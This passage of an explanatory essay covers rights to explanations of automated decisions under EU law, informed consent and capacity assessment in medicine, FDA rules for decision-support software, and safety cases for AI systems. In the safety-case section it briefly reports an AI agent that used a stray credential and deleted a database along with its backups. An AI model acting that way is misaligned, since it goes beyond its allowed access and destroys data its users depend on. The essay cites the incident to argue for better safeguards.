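None of these cases involved a computer, but they suggest what an automated decision would lack. A list of the factors that moved a score may be a true explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone considered what the refusal would do to this person, or whether the legislature intended that result. Although Canada's 2023 directive on automated decisions requires no more individual explanation at its top level than at the level below, a court applying *Vavilov* could still expect more for a person facing deportation than for someone who has lost a parking permit.

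### Europe's thresholds

European law mostly grants a right to an explanation only for decisions above a threshold. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

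Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing (Tech Policy Press, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*). Lawyers have argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) argues that Article 15 and the neighbouring articles mainly give people a right to information, not to a detailed explanation.

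On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step of the calculation, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

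The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that the company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A law cannot make a blanket exception to Article 15 for trade secrets.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could avoid it by having an employee sign off each refusal. The Court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

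Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also reaches decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Someone whom such a decision affects significantly, and in their view harmfully, can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, apart from critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The list includes certain systems used in these areas:

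- biometric identification and emotion recognition;
- education, hiring and the management of workers;
- access to public benefits, credit, emergency services, and life and health insurance;
- policing, migration and asylum;
- the courts and elections.

A system on the list may be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, so a credit-scoring system normally remains high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

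These laws have different start dates. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most of the duties concerning the listed high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until as late as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk could leave the right with little to apply to in the meantime. A borrower who asks for an explanation before December 2027 therefore has a stronger basis under the GDPR than under the AI Act. A revised EU directive that has applied since 20 November 2026 also lets applicants for ordinary consumer credit, but not mortgages, ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit check and for a human review.

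### What to tell the refused applicant

Suppose the bank in the loan example lends only to people whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would be at most 40 per cent of their income. An adequate explanation of a refusal might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the bank should cover | What the letter might say | How the applicant can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided | Our scoring system recommended refusal, and a loan officer agreed | Ask whether the officer looked at anything besides the score |
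| The facts it used | Income $3,000 a month; debt payments $1,380, including $240 for a car loan | Correct a wrong figure |
| The main reason | Your payments would take 46 per cent of your income, and our limit is 40 | Understand the refusal |
| Why that reason counts | Borrowers above the limit fall behind far more often | Argue that the rule is unfair or doesn't fit their case |
| What would change the result | Total payments of $1,200 or less | Borrow less, or pay off a debt first |
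| What to do next | Send documents to a named officer, who can reverse the decision | Contest it |

If the applicant paid off the car loan in January, the payments should be $1,140, or 38 per cent of income, and the refusal was a mistake. To discover this, the applicant needed to know the figure used in the decision and where it came from. A statement that "credit history" was the most important factor would hardly have revealed the mistake.

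Few scoring models are this simple. A model with hundreds of inputs may have no single limit, and many changes could turn a refusal into an approval. The bank has to choose which ones to mention, and should prefer changes that the applicant could realistically make. But it should not leave out a factor merely because nobody can change it. Telling the 55-year-old in Górski's example that a younger applicant would have got the loan doesn't help them plan, but it would be very useful to a lawyer. The bank also should not suggest that one change guarantees approval, since the applicant's other circumstances may change before the next application. The letter's value also depends on how accurately it describes what the model did, which an applicant can't check alone.

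For the €10 phone contract, two or three sentences would be enough to give the main reason, say where the data came from and explain how to correct errors in it. The loan applicant needs the reasoning behind the rule and a person with the power to reverse the decision. If the applicant has said that a house purchase will fall through on Friday, the officer should also address this, preferably before then.

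### Small decisions that add up

Europe's threshold and the Canadian scale are both based on the idea that the stakes of a decision help determine whether someone is owed an explanation. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) examine a simple version of this idea in *Algorithmic decision-making*. Under what they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, people have a right to an explanation for high-stakes decisions but not for low-stakes ones.

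They conclude that the thesis is too simple, because a decision with low stakes on its own can belong to a pattern of decisions whose combined stakes are high. They argue that even the low-stakes decision may then give the person affected a right to an explanation.

When a delivery app gives a job to someone else, a courier might lose $6, which hardly calls for an explanation. But if an unexplained mark on her record makes her miss five deliveries a day over 250 working days, she loses $7,500 a year. If people are entitled to an explanation because of the size of their loss, it shouldn't matter whether they lose the money all at once or $6 at a time. She can learn why she is losing work only if someone explains the small decisions.

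A defender of the thesis could amend it so that the right applies when either the decision or a pattern it belongs to has high stakes. This seems correct, but as Munch and colleagues point out, it makes the right more demanding than people had recognised and the thesis much harder to apply.

Repeated refusals may go unnoticed because the company that refused the phone contract doesn't know whether a landlord and an electricity supplier have turned the same customer away. A scoring company that supplies all three is better placed to know, which is a good practical reason to make it explain its scores, as the Court of Justice did with Dun & Bradstreet.

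Another problem is that almost any decision belongs to some pattern. Years of film recommendations may shape what a person watches, so if every pattern counts, Netflix owes an explanation for each recommendation. A reasonable limit would be to count only decisions that share a cause, affect the same person and together do serious harm. The courier's case meets that test, but most film recommendations don't. The courier would need only one explanation of the mark, what it does and how to remove it, rather than 1,250 separate ones.

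### Consent, self-direction and fair procedure

*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases that right on trust and informed consent rather than on the stakes. When people hand over their data, neither they nor the company can foresee everything an algorithm will do with it, so their consent is incomplete. They give it trusting that the company will account for itself later, and Kim and Routledge argue that this gives them a right to an explanation after the event.

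*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) surveys several other accounts. Kate Vredenburgh grounds the right to an explanation in self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't plan around them or complain when an official breaks them. Bram Vaassen appeals to autonomy, since people can't direct their own lives if they don't know how their conduct affects what happens to them. Seth Lazar appeals to legitimacy, on the grounds that those who exercise power over others should be able to show that they are using it properly.

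On these accounts, an institution can owe an explanation even when little is at stake. A city that fines someone $20 should still tell them why, because they need to know the reason to dispute the fine or avoid another one.

But the same accounts give good reason to explain more when more is at stake. Someone refused a mortgage has more to plan around, and more need to contest the decision, than someone refused a shop discount. The consent account is the hardest to match to the stakes, because what it requires depends on what people reasonably trusted the company to do. A small but surprising use of someone's medical data might call for a fuller explanation than a large but expected one.

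### The case against any such right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, whatever the stakes. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the reasons citizens owe each other, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas of social or natural science.

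They allow an exception when only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

The case for explaining a decision to the person affected depends largely on how often explanations catch errors that audits miss. An audit can show that a bank's scores are accurate on average and treat men and women alike, but it won't show that one applicant's record still lists a car loan she has paid off. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument suggests that people could find such errors without any explanation of the decision if they could see and correct their data. That would work for a bank that holds ten facts about each applicant. With 500 facts, most people would need to know which ones mattered before they could tell where to look, and correct data can still lead to a wrong decision if the rule is bad. Nobody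 can know how often explanations catch such errors unless institutions record how often people use them to win a correction.

Their complaint about singling out automation seems partly right, because an applicant whom a loan officer rejects on a hunch needs reasons as much as one whom software rejects. The *Vavilov* rule avoids this problem because it applies to officials whether or not they use software.

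### The role given to the AI

Other critics of explanation requirements say that accuracy is what matters. Buijsman traces their view to the idea that a procedure is fair if it gives the right result often enough, as a trial does when it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. On this view, higher stakes are a reason to pick the most accurate system, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Alex John London makes this argument about medicine, where a less accurate system means more missed diagnoses.

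Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people have the last word. In one experiment he describes, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They scored 53.9 per cent, slightly below the 55.5 per cent scored by people without help, mostly because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the AI. In other studies people followed the AI too readily. These results show that an accurate system isn't enough, but they leave open whether explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available for complex models are typically inadequate.

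If high-stakes decisions strictly required an explanation of the AI system itself, institutions would have to stop using many of these systems. Buijsman thinks someone needs to be able to explain the final decision, and that this depends more on the AI's role than on whether anyone understands its inner workings. He would avoid arrangements in which the AI effectively decides and a person merely checks its output. An opaque system can still support people who make the decision themselves and can explain it without referring to the system.

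For example, a bank could use an opaque model to read an applicant's payslips and find the debts listed in their bank statements. The officer would check those figures, apply the 40 per cent limit and explain the refusal completely without mentioning the model. If the model instead produces a score of 412 and the officer approves everyone above 500, the only reason the officer can give is the score.

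This is attractive where people can state a workable rule, but less convincing where the model's advantage comes from patterns nobody can put into words. In those cases, giving up the score may mean more wrong refusals. Officers may also make up their minds from the score and then write respectable reasons for the decision. A model can influence the result even in a supporting role. If it overlooks some of an applicant's income, it has shaped the decision before the officer starts. Article 86 helps because it entitles the applicant to be told what part the AI played, as well as the main elements of the decision.

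### Scaling without a sharp line

Most of these objections apply only to a fixed cutoff between decisions that carry a right to an explanation and decisions that don't. The courier's lost deliveries show that applying a cutoff to each decision separately will miss serious harms, but that is no reason to explain a $6 decision as fully as a refused mortgage. Vredenburgh's concern with self-advocacy suggests that people should get some reason even for a small fine, but they could still get a fuller explanation for a large one. A fixed cutoff also treats a €10 phone contract the same for everyone, although the customer may need the phone to find work.

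Karlan and Kugelberg argue that explanations seldom secure anything that audits, appeals or better data wouldn't secure more cheaply. If they are right, higher stakes are a reason to spend more on these alternatives, not on longer letters. Accuracy-first critics would agree. The three *Mathews* factors partly answer this argument, because they include a safeguard's value as well as the size of the loss. Reasons are most useful when the affected person knows something the institution doesn't, such as that they have repaid a loan, and there is still time to act on it.

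Reasons are worth much less when there is nothing more to find out. Suppose a city assigns places at an oversubscribed school by lottery. A family's future may seem to depend on the draw, but "your number did not come up" explains the result completely. The family might reasonably want proof that the draw was fair, but a longer explanation wouldn't help them. So high stakes alone don't determine how long an explanation should be.

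Because the person affected usually knows how much they stand to lose and the institution often doesn't, it makes sense to send everyone a short, specific reason with the data behind it, and a fuller account to anyone who asks. Article 15 of the GDPR already works on request. But people with little time or confidence, or a poor grasp of the language, are less likely to ask, and they often have the most to lose. For decisions such as stopping a benefit or refusing a home loan, the institution should send the full reasons without waiting for a request.

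## Disclosure and consent in medicine

A bank explains a loan decision after making it, but a doctor who proposes an operation has to explain it beforehand, because the patient decides whether to have it. Medicine has one rule for what the doctor must tell the patient, and another for how well the patient must understand before the doctor acts on the answer. The two are easy to confuse because both become stricter as the danger grows.

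### Which risks a doctor must disclose

The classic American ruling on disclosure is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon, William Spence, operated on his back without telling him that the operation could paralyse him, a risk Spence put at about 1 per cent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he couldn't move his lower body.

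In *Canterbury v Spence*, Judge Spottswood Robinson based the duty to disclose on what a patient would want to know, whereas earlier courts had mostly looked at what doctors customarily told their patients. Under his standard, doctors must disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding. Even if the doctor thinks the answer is obvious, "it is the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to choose (passage reproduced by Hong Kong Polytechnic University).

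The UK Supreme Court (2015) adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. According to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, her doctor didn't mention a 9 to 10 per cent risk of a serious complication during birth because most women who were told of it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders became stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

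The UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have warned Montgomery about the complication itself, whereas a lower court had focused on the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was well under 1 per cent. The Supreme Court also held that a risk's significance depends on more than its percentage. A 20 per cent chance of a sore throat hardly matters to anyone, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent hoarseness could determine a singer's choice. Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out the alternatives. A patient might accept a 1 per cent risk of paralysis to avoid death within a month, but not to avoid six weeks of physiotherapy.

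A patient may also attach significance to a risk that wouldn't change the decision. Someone who would have heart surgery whatever the odds may still want to know them in order to make a will. Material risk is therefore broader than the value of information, since a fact has value in that sense only if it could change the choice. *Canterbury* applied the narrower test only when a patient sued. To win damages, the patient had to show that a reasonable person who knew the risk would have refused the treatment.

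Lee (2011), in *Informed Consent*, quotes Robinson's two exceptions. The first applies in an emergency when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and the harm from not treating is imminent and greater than any harm the treatment threatens. A conscious patient with a burst appendix should still hear the main risks, if only in two sentences. The second applies when hearing about the risk would itself harm the patient. Robinson refused to extend it to patients who might simply say no to treatment, which was roughly the reason Montgomery's doctor gave four decades later for not mentioning a risk.

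### How well the patient must understand

A patient may not understand what a doctor tells them, even when the doctor discloses everything. Decision-making capacity, also called competence, is the ability to make a particular decision. Patients with this capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. If a patient lacks it, someone else decides for them.

In 1984 the ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale for the ability a patient needs to make a medical decision. If a treatment is safe and clearly beneficial, a patient who accepts it needs only to be aware of the situation and agree. If the benefits are less certain or the risks greater, the patient must understand the options and choose between them. A patient whose choice looks dangerous and irrational to almost everyone else must also appreciate what it will mean for them and be able to give reasons for it. Allen Buchanan and Dan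 Brock developed the idea by requiring more ability the worse the patient's choice seems for their own well-being, compared with the alternatives.

Suppose a man who is slightly confused after an operation refuses a sleeping pill because he doesn't like pills. A nurse can accept this without further questions, because at worst he will have a bad night. *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (Pugh, 2024) describes a patient called Joe who needs a simple, safe operation that could save him from an early cancer. If Joe says only that he doesn't like operations, the sliding scale requires much more of him, because the stakes are higher. He would have to show that he knows he has cancer and what will probably happen without surgery, and explain how refusing fits with what he cares about. He may still refuse. Doctors respect Jehovah's Witnesses who turn down life-saving blood transfusions, for example.

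English courts have used similar language. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, quote the judgment in *Re T*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." They also report that clinicians widely accept the idea.

### Accepting and refusing the same treatment

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that risk shouldn't affect what counts as competence. An assessor should look at how a person decides, which can't be judged from the decision's likely result. He also worried that doctors who favour paternalism would set the standard so high that no patient could refuse them. Requiring doctors to obey competent patients means little if a doctor can call patients incompetent whenever their choices are risky enough.

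*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia who had trouble swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity. If her abilities were the same both times, the judgment about her capacity depended on how likely those foods were to choke her.

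The sliding scale also has the odd consequence that Joe might have enough capacity to accept his operation but not enough to refuse it, although he needs the same information for both. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert reject this in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, arguing that anyone competent to consent to a treatment is competent to refuse it in the same circumstances. Otherwise, Joe's doctor seems to be offering him a choice while allowing him only to accept.

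Defenders of the scale have several replies. Ian Wilks, for example, compares the patient with an acrobat of middling skill, who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. But Pugh points out that staying safe is part of being good at tightrope walking and not part of making one's own decision, since people can knowingly choose what is bad for them.

Govert den Hartogh, in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, rejects the asymmetry between consent and refusal but keeps the sliding scale. The patient is choosing between having the operation and not having it, so if either option is dangerous, the choice may require more ability, whichever option the patient prefers. This is more consistent, but it means that Joe's "yes" needs as much scrutiny as his "no", and few hospitals question patients who agree with the doctor.

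Thomas Douglas argues that the stakes should affect how capacity is tested. A patient either has the capacity to decide for himself or doesn't, but an assessor can't observe this directly and may get it wrong. If the assessor wrongly concludes that a patient has capacity, little harm follows when the patient has agreed to a beneficial operation, but he may die if he has refused one. Douglas would therefore require a patient who refuses to do better on the test. This is again a confidence threshold that depends on how bad each error would be.

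Pugh objects that Douglas counts only one of the errors. Operating on a competent man against his will is also a grave wrong, and it is worse the more the decision matters to his life. Raising the pass mark makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Pugh would keep the pass mark fixed and require better evidence when the stakes are high, such as a specialist's opinion or relatives' accounts of whether the patient has always felt this way.

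In an invented example, 100 patients refuse an operation like Joe's, and 80 of them have capacity. If a short interview misjudges one in ten patients in each group, doctors will overrule 8 competent patients and leave 2 incompetent ones untreated. A higher pass mark might change those figures to 16 and 1, and a fuller assessment might change them to 4 and 1. The fuller assessment is clearly better if there is time for it, though it costs money and can distress a patient who feels under suspicion. As Kaplow argued about trials, more serious errors on both sides are a reason to spend more on accuracy.

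Pugh's proposal doesn't cover cases where the evidence is still evenly balanced after a thorough assessment. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, and in England the law presumes that adults have capacity. Wilks adds that assessing people less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, just as an easier exam does. Pugh answers that an easy exam lets students pass without learning the material, but it doesn't change what counts as learning it.

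The dispute is not settled. Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported requiring greater decision-making ability as risk rises, 12 supported changing only the evidence required to show that ability, and seven took neither view. In practice, the two main views mostly lead a doctor to assess a patient more carefully before accepting a dangerous refusal.

### An AI-recommended dose

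Digoxin treats some irregular heartbeats, but a dose only slightly too high can cause dangerous ones. The kidneys remove the drug from the body, so people with weak kidneys need less. Suppose an AI system recommends 125 micrograms a day for a 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys.

The idea of material risk in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* applies fairly well to AI, although neither case involved software. If a patient's doctor has checked the dose an AI recommended and would have prescribed the same, the AI played about the same part as a pocket calculator. If the doctor is relying on the system and can't say why the dose is right, most patients would probably want to know. If the patient has already said that she distrusts AI, its role is material for her under *Montgomery* even if nobody else would care.

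Telling a patient that a dosing system is "96 per cent accurate" is not much use, because she needs to know what happens to the other 4 per cent. Suppose that among 100 patients like her, the system gets the dose wrong for four, and one of them becomes ill before a blood test reveals the error. Doctors working alone get the dose wrong for nine, and two become ill. She can use those figures to compare her options. If she is over 65 and the developer tested the system mostly on younger people, the doctor should say that nobody has good figures for someone of her age.

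She should also hear about the alternatives, such as a lower starting dose or a different drug. A blood test after a week makes an error easier to catch, which lowers the stakes and allows a shorter conversation. Three or four sentences might be enough to tell her that a computer program suggested the dose from her weight and kidney results and the doctor checked it, that about one person in 100 gets ill from too much of the drug, that she will have a blood test next week, and that she should ring at once if she feels sick or her vision turns yellow.

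To accept, she needs to understand what the drug is for, its main danger and what to watch for, but not how a neural network works. If she refuses, the doctor should find out whether she is refusing only the AI's help or all treatment. Refusing the AI's help is low-risk when the doctor can work out the dose another way, and the doctor can agree to it. Refusing all treatment may be dangerous, so the doctor should check more carefully whether she understands. A doctor who treats her dislike of AI as evidence of incapacity is misusing the sliding scale.

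The doctor needs different information from the patient. They need to see the weight, kidney result and potassium level that the system used, how recent each one is, and which expected values were missing. They also need to know what links those facts to the dose, and whether anyone has tested the system on patients like this one. A kidney result from before the patient's last illness could make the dose dangerous, and showing the date lets the doctor notice this.

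### Software whose basis a clinician can check

American regulation depends partly on whether the doctor can make such checks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which include much medical software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out in January and is not binding. A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

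- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the program's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show how the recommendation applies to this patient and flag missing data. The developer should put the most important information first so that detail doesn't overwhelm the doctor.

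One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The program still doesn't meet the guidance's standard because doctors can't tell which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables drove the recommendation. A program that ranks treatments for depression also fails because it doesn't provide the full studies behind the ranking or show which ones best match the patient.

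A program that fails remains under the FDA's oversight as a device, so the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. The law therefore accepts either the doctor's ability to check the recommendation or the regulator's ability to check the product as a safeguard. An opaque model can qualify through the regulator's check.

In the guidance's digoxin examples, a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the drug can be exempt, but one that judges whether the drug has poisoned a patient and indicates the antidote is a device, because it directs treatment in an urgent situation. The dosing system in the example would probably be exempt if it offered several suitable doses and the reasons for each. If it named a single dose, it would more likely be a device, although the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and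 the program meets the other conditions.

Urgent decisions always fail the independent-review condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, while one that predicts trouble within 24 hours may be regulated. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The principle is still sound, because when nobody will have time to read an explanation, the evidence has to exist before anyone uses the system.

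None of the four conditions concerns how much harm an error would do. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if doctors can review the studies behind it, even though a poor choice could be fatal. The government can bring an exempt program back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must issue a formal order to do so. The scheme thus relies heavily on doctors actually reviewing the evidence available to them, but the FDA warns that people trust automated suggestions too readily, especially under time pressure.

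### Accuracy or an explanation

Some critics oppose any use of opaque models in high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should instead use models simple enough to understand, partly because these are often just as accurate. There is little reason to choose an opaque model when that is true, but the choice is harder when the opaque model makes fewer mistakes.

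Alex John London replies that doctors have never insisted on understanding why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Plausible explanations have also misled them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that those beats led to sudden death. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explaining how a treatment works.

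An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The researchers found the problem because they could read one of their models. A randomised trial of the model in use might also have found it, but only after some patients had been harmed.

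The comparison with drugs has another weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model may perform worse in a hospital with different patients or record-keeping, and its developer may update it. London's argument is strongest for systems that researchers have tested for their effect on patients' outcomes, in settings like the one where they will be used.

Few systems have that kind of evidence yet, though results on test cases are now strong. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of experts. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. On 304 very difficult published cases, it found the expected diagnosis 83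 per cent of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it 36 per cent of the time with reference materials and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47.

If the emergency result carried over to a hospital, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more of every 1,000 such patients than physicians working alone. Not all of them would benefit, since many would recover anyway or get the right diagnosis later. If a prompt diagnosis prevented serious harm for one in 20 of the 330, withholding the system solely because it lacked an explanation would result in serious harm to about 16 people in every 1,000.

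The study used simulated cases, and EconoTimes notes that it compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and didn't measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' own. Until such results exist, a hospital could let the system suggest diagnoses and tests while a doctor decides. A doctor may not know why the system suggested a rare disease but can still order the test that would confirm it. If no test can confirm the diagnosis and the treatment is risky, the doctor needs stronger evidence that the system is right for similar patients.

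Strong hospital results would also change what doctors have to disclose. *Montgomery* requires them to tell patients about reasonable alternatives as well as risks. If a well-tested system diagnosed a condition far more reliably than the patient's doctor, a reasonable patient would want to know it was available, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

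## Safety cases and graded evidence for systems

A doctor who has no time to check an urgent recommendation has to rely on evidence that other people gathered about the software beforehand, as does a company whose agent can delete a database in nine seconds. Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Normally, whoever wants to use the system has to make the case that it is acceptably safe.

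### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three core parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence establishes facts (a test result, for example), and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A usable case also needs a context, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds, and a list of remaining doubts, which engineers call defeaters. A small case for the database agent might look like this:

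| Part | Database agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 25,000 of the agent's deletions destroys data that somebody needs and nobody can restore |
| Context | The agent clears out old test databases for one company, using one version of the model and a fixed set of tools and credentials |
| Argument | Permanent loss requires a wrong deletion and a failed backup; both are rare, and they have no common cause |
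| Evidence | Trial deletions on copies of the company's systems, practice restores, and a review of what the credentials allow |
| Remaining doubts | One command might delete a database and its backup; the agent might find another credential; the trials might be easier than real work |

The figure of 1 in 25,000 comes from the earlier example, in which a wrong deletion cost $500,000 and asking the owner cost $20.

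The PocketOS deletion would have defeated this safety case for two reasons, because the agent used a stray credential and its one command also removed the backups. The company could address both problems by keeping its backups in an account that no credential available to the agent can open, then asking testers to use the agent's machine to try to delete them.

That answer changes the system as well as the document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their example is a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted a coding agent to write its product software. Looking for weak points in the argument led them to revise the system and the deployment decision too.

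People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for claiming that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and citing evidence without explaining why that evidence is enough. In the database case, thousands of successful trials support the claim only if someone can show that the trial tasks resemble the real ones.

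AI also makes the context hard to define. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally build a system to a specification and then justify that fixed design, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. If a company rents a model, the provider may also update it, and evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Providers could help by publishing safety cases for customers to build on, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that the leading developers don't.

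### Grading the evidence by consequence

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a failure would do. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of allowed failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failing when called on | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
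| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The middle column applies to protection that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the right-hand column to functions in frequent or continuous use. Suppose a chemical tank would burst once every 10 years without its valve, and the operator will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it needs SIL 3.

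Engineers can't measure such low rates for new software, so the standard also grades the methods they use. At SIL 1 it makes no recommendation about formal methods, which describe a program mathematically so that engineers can prove properties of it. It recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Someone independent can carry out the safety assessment at SIL 1, but SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation.

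Aviation grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. The main standard, DO-178C, sets these requirements:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
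| D | Minor, such as inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Testing also becomes more thorough at each level from C to A. Suppose a program allows a deletion only if a database is old, unused and backed up. At Level C, the tests must run every instruction at least once. At Level B, they must also make the program both allow and refuse a deletion. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself, which takes at least four tests. A program that ignored the backup condition could pass at Level B but not at Level A.

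DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software, and engineers have little direct evidence of how much each extra method reduces failures. The methods also suit programs with explicit rules much better than neural networks, where running every line of code reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave. A company could still apply them to the small program that allows or blocks the agent's deletions. For the most advanced AI models, no standard links the level of risk to the amount of assurance work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves developers to decide how much is enough.

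### Influence and consequence

The harm a wrong decision would do isn't the only thing that matters, because a model may play a large or small part in the decision. Medical engineers deal with this in a standard for computer models called ASME V&V 40, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) adapts its main ideas to AI in drug development. The FDA rates two things separately:

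- model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence;
- decision consequence, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, whatever part the model plays.

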